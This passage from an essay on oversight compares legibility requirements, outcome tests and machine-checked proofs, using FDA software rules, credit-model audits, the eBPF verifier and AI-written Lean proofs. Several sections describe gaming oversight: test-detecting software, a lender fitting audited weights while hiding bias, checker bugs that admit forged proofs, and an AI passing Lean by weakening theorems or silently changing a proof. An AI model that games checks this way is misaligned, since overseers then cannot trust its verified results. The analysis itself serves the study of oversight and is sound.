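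A less accurate model that doctors understand might also do patients more good than a black box if the doctors know when to ignore its advice. This is a fair objection to ranking models by accuracy alone, but a supporter of outcome tests can accept it and run the trial on doctors using each model instead of testing the models alone.

### Advice that a doctor can check

American law on medical software uses both methods. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software that advises health professionals, provided it meets four criteria. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains them, the software must:

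- not analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous trace of the heartbeat;
- work from medical information of the ordinary kind, such as test results and clinical guidelines;
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient;
- enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

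The fourth criterion is a legibility requirement, but the penalty for failing it is mild. Software that fails any of the four criteria is regulated as a device and may need clearance or approval before sale. The law does not ban software whose advice doctors cannot check, but the agency can ask the maker for evidence that it works. The NRC makes a similar concession for control systems simple enough to test exhaustively.

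One of the FDA's examples is a program that searches a database of clinical studies and recommends a ranked list of cancer drugs. To meet the fourth criterion, it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, the basis of the ranking, and a note of which studies best match the patient. A program that raises an alarm when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, does not qualify, because the doctor has to act before having time to check the reasoning. The FDA adds that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry. Advice that a doctor could easily follow with more time can therefore be illegible in an emergency.

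The FDA does not require doctors to be able to follow an algorithm's calculation. It recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, which data they used and how it performed in clinical studies, however complex the software is. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, an official says that even software built on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its advice. Since the doctor's review includes the results of validation studies, a doctor can satisfy this legibility requirement largely by reading about an outcome test.

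The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers a professional options, so a program that produces one specific diagnosis or treatment fails it. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify. If the same program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the agency will treat it as a device,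 because the doctor would not have enough time to review the basis for the prediction.

The FDA also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, and advised makers to put the most useful information first to avoid overwhelming the reader. Congress's four criteria did not change. The agency is now more lenient about how many answers a program gives, but it still insists that a professional be able to check them.

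Evidence on how well this arrangement protects patients is limited. In July 2026, more than nine years after the Act, the agency asked the public how the exempted software affects patient safety, as Mondaq's *Drawing The Device Line* (2026) reports.

The FDA is considering a purer outcome test for medical devices that use generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the agency accepts that nobody can test every input such a device might receive, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It suggests assessing the devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors, first with tests of knowledge, communication and safe behaviour, and then with evidence from real or realistic clinical work. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is also considering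 whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper sets no policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses.

The comparison with doctors is appealing but uncertain. An examiner asks a candidate a few hundred questions and infers what else the candidate knows from long experience of which kinds of medical knowledge go together in people. A student who can manage a difficult case of diabetes, for example, almost certainly knows what insulin is. Examiners have much less experience of which abilities go together in an AI system, so the same score is weaker evidence of what else the system can do.

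### A regulator who sees part of a credit score

A drug regulator approves or refuses a finished product, but other overseers want to influence how a firm designs a model that they will never fully understand. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) worked out when an overseer does better by influencing the design of such a model than by insisting on an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for people to follow.

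In the lending example, a lender builds a formula that predicts repayment from a borrower's credit file. The lender wants the most accurate prediction, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error. The regulator wants something slightly different, perhaps a smaller gap between the scores of majority and minority borrowers, or scores that remain reliable in a recession. If *f* is the lender's ideal score, *p* is the regulator's, and *d* is the difference between them, then *f* = *p* + *d*.

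In the case that they solve, the lender has no private information about borrowers. The regulator knows how repayment depends on what is in the files, and her only handicap is that the lender's formula has too many parts for her to take in. She can see a summary of it, which shows how the score rises or falls, on average, with each of a few chosen variables. (Technically, the summary is a linear regression of the score on those variables.) She has two policies to choose from:

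- **Simple models only.** The lender may use nothing but a weighted sum of a few variables. The regulator understands the whole formula and can dictate the weights.
- **An audit.** The lender may use any formula it likes, as long as the weights in the summary match the ones she has set.

Under an audit, the lender complies with the summary and does what suits it with everything the summary leaves out. Suppose the formula uses two facts, whether a borrower has defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. The regulator is worried because the credit line is a good sign in ordinary times but a bad one in a recession. If her summary covers only past defaults, the lender will go on counting the credit line in the borrower's favour, which she can prevent by having the summary cover it too.

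The cost of each policy to the regulator is the average squared distance between the score she gets and the score she wanted. If she allows only simple models, she loses whatever part of *p* a weighted sum of the chosen variables cannot reproduce. If she audits, the lender starts from *p* + *d*, and her control over the summary lets her subtract any weighted sum of the audited variables. What remains is the part of *d* that those variables cannot reproduce. Write *R*(*h*) for the average squared error left over when the best weighted sum of the variables is fitted to a function *h*. If both policies use the same variables, the audit is better exactly when

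*R*(*d*) < *R*(*p*).

The regulator should allow complex models when her disagreement with the lender is easier to describe in simple terms than her own ideal score is. *R*(*d*) is small when the two parties want nearly the same thing, since *d* is then small, and *R*(*p*) is large when the best score is complicated. When both conditions hold, limiting lenders to transparent models is inefficient because the regulator gives up a lot of accuracy to settle a minor disagreement.

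Suppose, for illustration, that *R*(*p*) is 4 and *R*(*d*) is 1, so the regulator's loss under the audit is a quarter of its loss under simple models. Because *R*(*d*) is an average of squares, doubling the disagreement for every borrower raises it to 4, and the two policies tie. If the disagreement triples instead, *R*(*d*) is 9 and the regulator should insist on simple models.

Simplicity sometimes creates a conflict where none existed. Suppose the lender and the regulator want the same prediction for any given borrower but care about different groups of borrowers. With unlimited data, a flexible formula can make the best prediction for everyone, so they have no reason to disagree. A simple formula has to sacrifice accuracy on some borrowers to gain it on others, and they will disagree about which borrowers should get the more accurate predictions.

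The regulator can also improve the audit by choosing which variables the summary includes. General-purpose tools for explaining models pick the variables that account for most of the score's behaviour. Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the two parties want different predictions, she does better to pick the variables that best account for *d*. If she is worried about racial disparities, she should audit the variables that best predict a borrower's race, even if they reveal less about repayment.

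### What the lending records showed

To try the policies on real data, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Each file contained 518 variables, and the models predicted whether the borrower would default within two years. The researchers built the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. The complex models were boosted trees, which add together the results of many small decision trees. The simple models were weighted sums of five variables, and the audits also covered five variables. None of the models used a borrower's race directly, but the researchers estimated it from names and addresses to measure disparities.

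In the first experiment, the regulator wanted to narrow the gap in average scores between majority and minority borrowers. The table also shows the gap in approval rates if the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
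| Simple model chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general-purpose audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted audit | about 0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted audit removed almost all of the gap and raised the error by about 10%. The regulator's simple model raised the error by 22% and still left a gap of one percentage point.

The second experiment was about recessions. For illustration, the researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom card companies had recently turned down would all repay in good times and all default in bad times. The regulator cared only about accuracy in bad times, while the lender gave bad times a weight of 20%. The bad-times error was 0.1555 under the targeted audit, compared with 0.1752 for the regulator's simple model and 0.1778 with no restriction. The general-purpose audit did nearly as well, at 0.1564.

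Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender and the regulator both prefer a well-audited complex model to any simple one. Their published errors support this for the regulator, but less clearly for the lender in the recession experiment. There, the lender's weighted error is about 0.131 with the complex model under the targeted audit, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model, and 0.123 with a simple model the lender chose for itself.

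The simple models in the comparison were also rather weak. A weighted sum of all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of the boosted trees. About 85% of the accuracy that the lender lost by using the simple model therefore came from discarding 513 variables, and only 15% from giving up the trees. An overseer could look up any of the 518 weights, though nobody could keep them all in mind at once, and if the overseer accepted such a model as legible, requiring legibility would reduce accuracy much less. Even a model with a single input, a commercial credit score, had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model under the targeted audit. The researchers do not report that model's approval gap, though, and the credit score itself condenses a great deal of information. However, complex models with audits still did better when the researchers raised the number of variables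 in the simple models and the audits to ten and then to twenty.

### Harms that trials and audits miss

Suppose that a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and that 3,000 patients take it in trials. The drug has a 74% chance of killing none of them, and if it does kill one, the researchers may put the death down to chance. If a million people then take the drug, it will kill about 100. Trials can also miss delayed harm. A drug that causes cancer after 15 years will pass a three-year trial, however many patients take part.

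Drug regulators deal with both problems by monitoring drugs after approval and withdrawing those that prove dangerous. This works tolerably well because a dangerous drug usually harms patients one at a time, so the first deaths can serve as a warning that protects other patients. It would be a poor way to regulate a device whose first serious failure might contaminate a city.

Drug regulators also have less choice than overseers of software, because they cannot make the human body easier to understand. A programmer can often rewrite a program so that others can follow it, as Ontario Hydro's engineers eventually did. London's examples are good evidence that people can safely use something they don't understand, but weaker evidence that an overseer should forgo understanding when it would take only modest effort.

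Concealed harm is the most serious problem. Drug trials are rarely designed to catch it, because a molecule has the same effects on a patient whether or not anyone is running a trial. But a designer can make a product behave differently during a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

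Someone reading the code might have caught this, but researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. That was also an outcome test, and Volkswagen had not prepared for it. A supporter of outcome tests can therefore reply that overseers need trials the proposer cannot distinguish from ordinary use. That is good advice, but it becomes harder to follow as proposers become cleverer. Such trials would also miss the kind of trap door that worried Anderson.

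The lending model has a similar limit. Blattner and colleagues assume a lender that is self-interested but doesn't try to deceive the regulator. It wants accurate predictions, so whatever the audit leaves uncontrolled is still an honest forecast. A lender that wanted to secretly favour certain borrowers, and knew which five variables the regulator would examine, could adjust the rest of its formula until those five weights came out right. The disagreement would then lie entirely outside the summary, so the audit would remove none of it, and *R*(*d*) would be as large as the disagreement. If that exceeded *R*(*p*), the regulator would do better with simple models, by the same inequality that favoured the audit before.

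A regulator could audit different variables, but to choose them she has to know what the lender is trying to do. The targeted audit worked well in the experiments because the researchers specified in advance how the lender and regulator disagreed. A regulator who looks for racial disparities may entirely miss that a lender is hiding risk.

Punishing bad results afterwards would deter some of this. Blattner and colleagues consider fining a bank whose borrowers default too often, and recommend combining such fines with audits. Results arrive late. In a recession, a careful bank may also lose money alongside a reckless one, so the regulator cannot easily tell bad decisions from bad luck. Banks that fear a fine for bad luck may become too cautious about lending.

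Finally, the model measures harm by an average. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a formula that is completely wrong about one borrower in a million adds at most 0.000001 to the average squared error, which was 0.0934 even for the best model. A bank can ignore an error that small because one bad loan costs it little. If the one case in a million were a reactor that failed to shut down, the average would be almost the same, so the model would give the regulator no reason to prefer the simpler design.

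## The case for accepting proofs that a simple checker can verify

If a proof shows that a reactor's protection program always sends the shutdown signal when it should, it covers rare cases as well as common ones. When proposers can supply such proofs, an overseer can check them instead of reading or testing the designs. She keeps default-deny, but asks for a proof with each design and runs a small program to check it. She admits the design if every step of the proof follows from the earlier ones, and otherwise refuses it. Nobody has to understand the design itself, so proposers are free to submit obscure ones.

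This is practical because checking a proof usually takes far less skill than finding one. Suppose the overseer accepts only numbers that are not prime, and somebody proposes 1,022,117. If she divides it by each prime in turn, she needs 169 divisions to find a factor. If the proposer tells her it is 1,009 × 1,013, she needs one multiplication. She doesn't have to trust him or know how he found the factors, and no amount of skill would let him get wrong factors past her check. But if he offers no factors, she refuses the number, even though it might well qualify.

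The case for accepting proofs depends on the statement to be proved and the checking program both being much simpler than the design.

### Code that carries its own proof

Two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to packet filters. A packet filter is a small program that picks out the network traffic an application wants to see. It runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty program there can damage everything else on the machine. Their section *Proof-Carrying Code* sets out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

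1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, which might state that a filter may read only bytes that belong to the packet.
2. The filter's author derives a formula from the filter's instructions and the policy. The formula is true only if no instruction can ever break the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the filter.
4. The kernel derives the formula again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it. If the proof is missing or wrong, the kernel refuses the filter.

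Suppose a filter ignores packets shorter than 64 bytes and reads the 20th byte of the rest. If *n* is the length of the packet, the formula is "for every *n*, if *n* ≥ 64 then *n* ≥ 20", which is easy to prove. If the author forgets to exclude short packets, the formula becomes "for every *n*, *n* ≥ 20". That is false for a 10-byte packet, so nobody can prove it. Someone who tampers with the filter after the author has attached the proof can't get an unsafe filter accepted either, because the kernel derives a formula from the altered code. If the old proof also proves that formula, the altered filter is safe.

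Necula and Lee wrote their filters in hand-tuned assembly language, which is fast but hard for people to read. The kernel took one to three milliseconds to check each proof and could then run the filter with no further safeguards. The filters ran faster than those made with the other methods of the time, so the overseer gave up no performance. The proposer had to produce the proof, which could be a heavy burden. A later project, ExoBPF, tried to bring the method to Linux, but its developers gave up after the proofs turned out to be very large.

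### How Linux checks programs before running them

Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel to filter traffic, measure performance or watch for intruders. The kernel runs an eBPF program only after a component called the *verifier* has established that the program is safe. *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) dates the verifier's first version to September 2014. The verifier has to find the argument for safety itself, whereas Necula and Lee's kernel requires the programmer to supply a proof.

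*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) lists what the verifier must establish, chiefly that the program uses only memory it is allowed to use and that it finishes on every input. The verifier does this by following the possible paths through the program without running it. It tracks the range of values that each register (a small store inside the processor) and each slot of temporary memory could hold (Linux kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*).

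For example, a program might read a byte from a packet, which can be anything from 0 to 255, and use it to look up an entry in a table numbered from 0 to 9. The verifier refuses this program because the byte could be greater than 9. If the programmer first tests whether the byte is less than 10, the verifier narrows the range to 0–9 on the branch where the test succeeds and allows the lookup there.

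Every test can double the number of paths, so 20 tests in a row can produce more than a million. To reduce the work, the verifier drops a path when an earlier one already covers it. For example, if it has found the rest of the program safe for all values from 0 to 9, it does not check again for values from 3 to 5.

Ranges are quick to calculate, but they don't record how one value depends on another. Cai and colleagues describe a program that stores two lists, one after the other, in a space of 800 bytes. If the first list takes up *u* bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − *u*, so it can never overrun the space. The verifier refuses it anyway:

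| Quantity | True value | Range the verifier calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the second list | *u* | 0 to 800 |
| Maximum length of the second list | 800 − *u* | 0 to 800 |
| Furthest point the second list can reach | always 800 | 0 to 1,600 |

A branch that never runs can also cause a false refusal. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) tested five safe programs, each with an unsafe operation on a branch that no input could reach. The standard verifier refused all five, and a version modified to recognise such branches accepted them. Compiler settings can cause false refusals too. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives a correct program of two short functions that the verifier refuses if it is compiled without optimisation.

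The verifier thus imposes something like a requirement that programs be legible to a machine, and programmers spend working time meeting it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get past the verifier, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 of them, the developers had broken up a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits. The developers of another program, BMC, had to split it into seven.

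### How the limits grew

At first the kernel rejected any eBPF program with more than 4,096 instructions. It also rejected any program with a loop, because a loop might never end. A programmer who wanted to repeat something 50 times had to have the compiler write out the instructions 50 times, which quickly used up the limit. Meanwhile, companies were moving much of their data-centre networking into eBPF, and they pressed for a higher limit.

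Linux 5.2, released in July 2019, let the verifier examine up to a million instructions for programs loaded by administrators, but kept the old limit of 4,096 for ordinary users. Linux 5.3 added support for bounded loops two months later. The verifier follows each repetition of a loop until it finds that the loop ends, so ten instructions repeated 100,000 times can use up the whole million.

Raising the limit did not lower the standard of safety, because a longer program still had to pass every check. The only drawback was that longer programs took more time to load. The kernel's developers took a greater risk when they made the verifier's reasoning more powerful. Late in 2019, because the verifier had been rejecting a safe program, they added a calculation that narrowed the ranges after certain comparisons. The calculation was wrong, and in March 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul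 exploited it at the Pwn2Own hacking contest to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a Linux machine. The developers then removed the calculation.

Another false admission came from the shortcut for dropping paths. In June 2019, the developers made the verifier record which exact values a program's safety depends on, so that it could ignore differences in the others and drop more paths. Researchers at Google found in 2023 that the verifier sometimes failed to record a value that mattered. It could then skip a dangerous path as if it had already checked it, which let an attacker read and write the kernel's memory. Anthropic's researchers have since found another bug in the verifier while testing ways to find errors with AI models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

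Anderson wanted a security mechanism to be small enough for people to analyse completely. The verifier's main source file has grown to more than 20,000 lines, partly because users complained about false refusals. Any code added to accept more safe programs could contain a mistake that lets a dangerous one through.

### Asking for a proof only when it is needed

Two recent projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework and Proof-Carrying BPF, try to avoid this trade-off by returning to Necula and Lee's idea. The verifier runs its usual analysis and needs an outside proof only for the operations it cannot show to be safe.

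In the example of the two lists, the kernel writes down the claim that *u* lies between 0 and 800 and that the second list runs past byte 800. A solver outside the kernel then looks for a refutation. The kernel need not trust the solver, because it checks the refutation itself. Cai and colleagues show a refutation that takes 33 steps and 852 bytes, most of which converts between number formats. The crucial step is the identity *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. With such proofs, the kernel can accept thousands of safe programs that it used to refuse.

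This approach depends on the checker being correct. The checker in the eBPF Certificate Framework has about 5,000 lines, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. It accepted some steps without checking them. One of its rules for comparing products holds for ordinary numbers but not for computer integers, which wrap around when they get too large. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 comes out as −128. A single false statement is enough to prove anything, so Cai and colleagues could use this rule to build a 13-step "refutation" that the checker accepted for every claim, including true ones. An attacker could have used it to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

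They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts only valid refutations. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that is also a *proof assistant*, meaning that a computer can check proofs written in it. On 1,588 real program files, kernels with Keel and with the old checker made the same decisions, loading 1,226 and refusing 362. Only Keel rejected the forged proofs, and it was also 1.3 times as fast. However, the part of the proof that connects Keel's code to its mathematical description is 52,398 lines long, and anyone who relies on Keel has to trust that Lean checked them correctly. They also have to trust the C compiler and the verifier, which writes the claim that the proof refutes. If the verifier writes the wrong claim, a valid refutation shows nothing about the program.

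### Proofs written by AI systems

Writing 52,398 lines of proof for a small component by hand would take most people too much work. Cai and colleagues had AI models do much of it and did not rely on the models to be correct, because Lean checked the result. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) made the general case that a model's nonsense does no harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

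Models have improved quickly at this work. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported in late 2025 that off-the-shelf models succeeded on 27% of the Lean tasks in a benchmark of verified programming. In October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* reported that AI agents had proved every theorem in a different benchmark, in a median of three minutes and for about a dollar each. Its authors sell verification, and they say they don't know how far the result applies to customers' software, where someone must write the specification from scratch.

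Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, have worked on proofs about existing software. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Another proof assistant, Rocq, checked the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines. The work also exposed faults that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appears only when the input is almost 64 megabytes long. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux.

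Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in August 2026. The proof took 11 days to write and is 13 million lines of Lean long. Inspectors working at the pace of the Darlington review would need almost 23,000 person-years to read it.

In that case mathematicians already understood a proof, which Andrew Wiles had published in 1995. They had no such proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that he did not understand it yet, but that a proof that satisfied so "picky" a computer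 would very probably satisfy him too. Hours after the announcement, the institute that offers a million-dollar prize for a proof still listed the problem as unsolved.

### When the checker is wrong

Kleppmann thought it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a checker, because checkers are small and themselves verified. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small part of the program that makes the final check on every proof. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood three days later, and that Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of his report. They had fixed another kernel bug the week before. Lean Language Reference's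 *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits that discovery to Patrick Hulin, who had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The usual remedy is to run several checkers written by different people, since another checker will probably catch an honest mistake that one misses. This helps less when the proposer is looking for bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) notes that an independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug behind the false disproof. But nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Extra checkers make forgery harder, but only a correct checker can give the overseer the guarantee she had with the prime factors, where greater cleverness didn't help the proposer at all.

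Supporters can fairly reply that a faulty checker is easier to fix than a faulty inspector. Once someone has fixed the bug, a computer can recheck every old proof, whereas an overseer who finds that her inspectors were careless must have people reread everything. Rechecking is close to a complete remedy in mathematics, where a false theorem does little damage before someone withdraws it, but it comes too late if a program has already run in the kernel and given an attacker control of the machine.

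### Asking for the right proof

An overseer can also have a perfect checker but demand proof of the wrong property. Suppose she wants a program that sorts lists, and demands a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this demand. She must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how many would be enough for a browser or a bank's payment system. Metz makes a related point in *Cyber Defence*, that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

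*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a post shared on the forum Hacker News by bumbledraven (2026), shows what such gaps look like. A bug hunter found two faults in a program that had a proof of correctness. One let an attacker halt the program, which nobody had thought to rule out in the specification. The other was in the software that Lean needs to run programs, which the proof assumed was correct.

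A proposer may also change the theorem on purpose. *FVSpec* (2026) warns that an AI system can pass Lean's check by adding an assumption or by proving a weaker statement than the one its users wanted. The overseer can guard against this by writing the theorem statement herself, where the proposer cannot alter it, and using a separate tool to confirm that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The Lean Language Reference recommends this for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". Anthropic's researchers did something similar for Fermat's Last Theorem by checking Claude's statement of it against the one in Lean's main public library.

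Someone still has to understand the statement being proved, so a legibility requirement still applies, but to the specification instead of the design. How much reading this saves depends on the project. *Lean Atlas* (2026) measured how much of six Lean projects people would have to read to be sure the main theorems meant what they seemed to mean. The share was 1% for a project about prime numbers and 73% for one about XMSS, a method of signing digital messages. The XMSS project consists mostly of definitions, and a wrong definition changes what a theorem means. If most software resembles XMSS more than number theory, overseers will save much less reading than the mathematical results suggest.

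Supporters have a stronger case when one specification covers many proposals. The Linux developers decided once what an eBPF program may do, and the verifier has applied those rules to every program since. The inspectors at Darlington had to start again with each new program. A specification that thousands of people rely on also gets more scrutiny than any single design would.

An overseer who wants reasons as well as safety faces a further difficulty, because a valid proof does not show that the explanation accompanying it is correct. OpenAI published a written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a version in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two do not match. For example, one estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives where the Lean version needs five, so Lean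 has checked only a weaker estimate. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also asked ChatGPT to translate a proof containing a wrong factorisation into Lean. It silently used the right factors and returned a correct proof, which therefore did not confirm the original argument. Such a mismatch does no harm if the overseer needs only the conclusion, but an overseer with an explanation duty may end up giving people reasons that nobody has checked.

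### Harms that nobody can specify

A specification is usable if someone can write it in terms the checker can process, and if designs that meet it avoid the harm. Memory errors and endless loops are good candidates for such specifications because they consist entirely of events inside the machine. Unauthorized file access is too, as long as the harm lies in the access itself. When the harm happens in the physical world, the proof also needs a model of that world. Proofs about ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, rest on assumptions about how aircraft move and how pilots respond. Engineers can measure how well these assumptions hold, so the proofs are still useful, but they are only as reliable as the measurements.

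No one has a usable specification of malicious purpose. In 2021, engineers from the software company Datadog demonstrated ebpfkit, a set of eBPF programs that hide an intruder on a machine and take the intruder's orders over the network. The Linux kernel's verifier accepts these programs because they use only permitted memory and always finish. A legitimate monitoring tool intercepts many of the same events inside the kernel. For the verifier to reject ebpfkit and accept the monitoring tool, the Linux developers would have to define malice in terms of registers and memory.

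Harms that depend on how people react are at least as difficult. A proof can establish that a control-room display shows the figure the program sent, but not that a tired operator will draw the right conclusion from it. Nobody can write a formula that separates all manipulative advice from honest advice, because the same words can mislead one reader and help another. There is also no formula for determining from a molecule's structure whether it is safe to swallow, so drug regulators rely on trials.

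Supporters of proofs can suggest proving something narrower when nobody can specify what good advice is. The overseer can demand a proof that the program giving the advice cannot connect to the network or open any file except the one it needs. This would help by preventing the program from stealing data, but it would not prevent bad advice, because the program must be able to show its advice to the user to be useful.

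## Whether inspectors find more faults in simpler designs

No proof can stop a program from giving bad advice, so someone has to read the advice and spot its faults. A legibility requirement also depends on people spotting faults, because some of the designs an overseer can read will be harmful. If people miss most of the faults in designs they can read, the overseer gives up the designs they can't read and gains little safety.

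Experiments on predictive models, computer programs and AI-written solutions suggest that working out what a design will do, feeling that one understands it, and noticing that it is wrong often don't go together.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with about 3,800 Americans, whom they recruited through a website for small paid jobs. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a predictive model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied, in two ways:

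- The model used either two of the facts or all eight.
- Participants either saw the weight that the model gave to each fact (a clear model) or saw no weights (a black box).

The clear model with two facts was simple enough to work out in one's head. It started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict (*g*), saw its prediction (*m*), and gave their own estimate of the price (*u*). |*m* − *g*| measures how badly the participant predicts the model, and |*m* − *u*| measures how far the participant's own estimate is from the model's prediction. Someone who understands the model well should have a small |*m* − *g*|. They should also keep |*m* − *u*| small when the model is about right and let it grow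 when the model is badly wrong.

The experiment ended with the hardest cases, including an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, because the amount the model added for bathrooms did not depend on the number of bedrooms.

Participants who saw the clear model with two facts were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the black box with eight facts, although both groups would have done better on average to accept its price. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a clear model corrected the inflated price less than people who saw a black box. The later experiments varied the conditions:

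| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did clear models make the large error harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote their own estimates before meeting the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no difference found with it |

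An obvious way for overseers to check their understanding of a model is to predict its output. The people with the simplest model predicted its output best, but they did worse at correcting its biggest mistake.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The weights may have distracted people from the apartment, so fewer of them noticed its odd layout. People who could work out the high price the model would predict may also have become attached to it. Those with a black box tended to guess too low a prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the missing bedrooms, and this low guess moved their final estimates in the right direction. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people without the warning still did worse with a clear model, so attachment to a guess can't be the whole explanation.

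Showing people more of a model did not always help them understand it. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight weights were worse than the others at predicting the model's output, and their own estimates for ordinary apartments were less accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the other results, but it gives a reason to doubt that a disclosed formula is legible just because every number in it is visible.

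A supporter of legibility can reply that these people were judging one price at a time, whereas an overseer would be judging the model. The researchers were looking for a fault and found one in the weights. They saw that the model would overvalue bathrooms, so they picked the apartment with three bathrooms. They note that a black box would have made this kind of analysis harder.

This reply works well for a regulator who inspects a model before anyone uses it. It works less well for a doctor who has a few minutes to review the basis for one recommendation, a review that American law on medical software expects. That doctor is in much the same position as the participants, but knows more about patients than most participants knew about Manhattan property. The doctor also has more reason to be careful, since participants earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of how good their estimates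 were.

### Reading programs and running them

Between 1982 and 1984, two computer scientists at the University of Maryland compared people who read programs with people who tested them. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, describe trials with 42 students and 32 professional programmers, most of whose work was on ground support software for satellites. Each person looked for faults in three short programs and used a different method on each:

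- **Reading.** The reader worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these results into an account of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. The analysts at Darlington later did something similar with tables.
- **Testing from the specification.** The tester chose inputs without seeing the code, including values at the edges of the permitted ranges, and compared the results with the specification.
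- **Testing from the code.** The tester chose inputs that would make the program execute every statement at least once, and saw the specification only afterwards.

The table gives the average number of faults that people found in each program.

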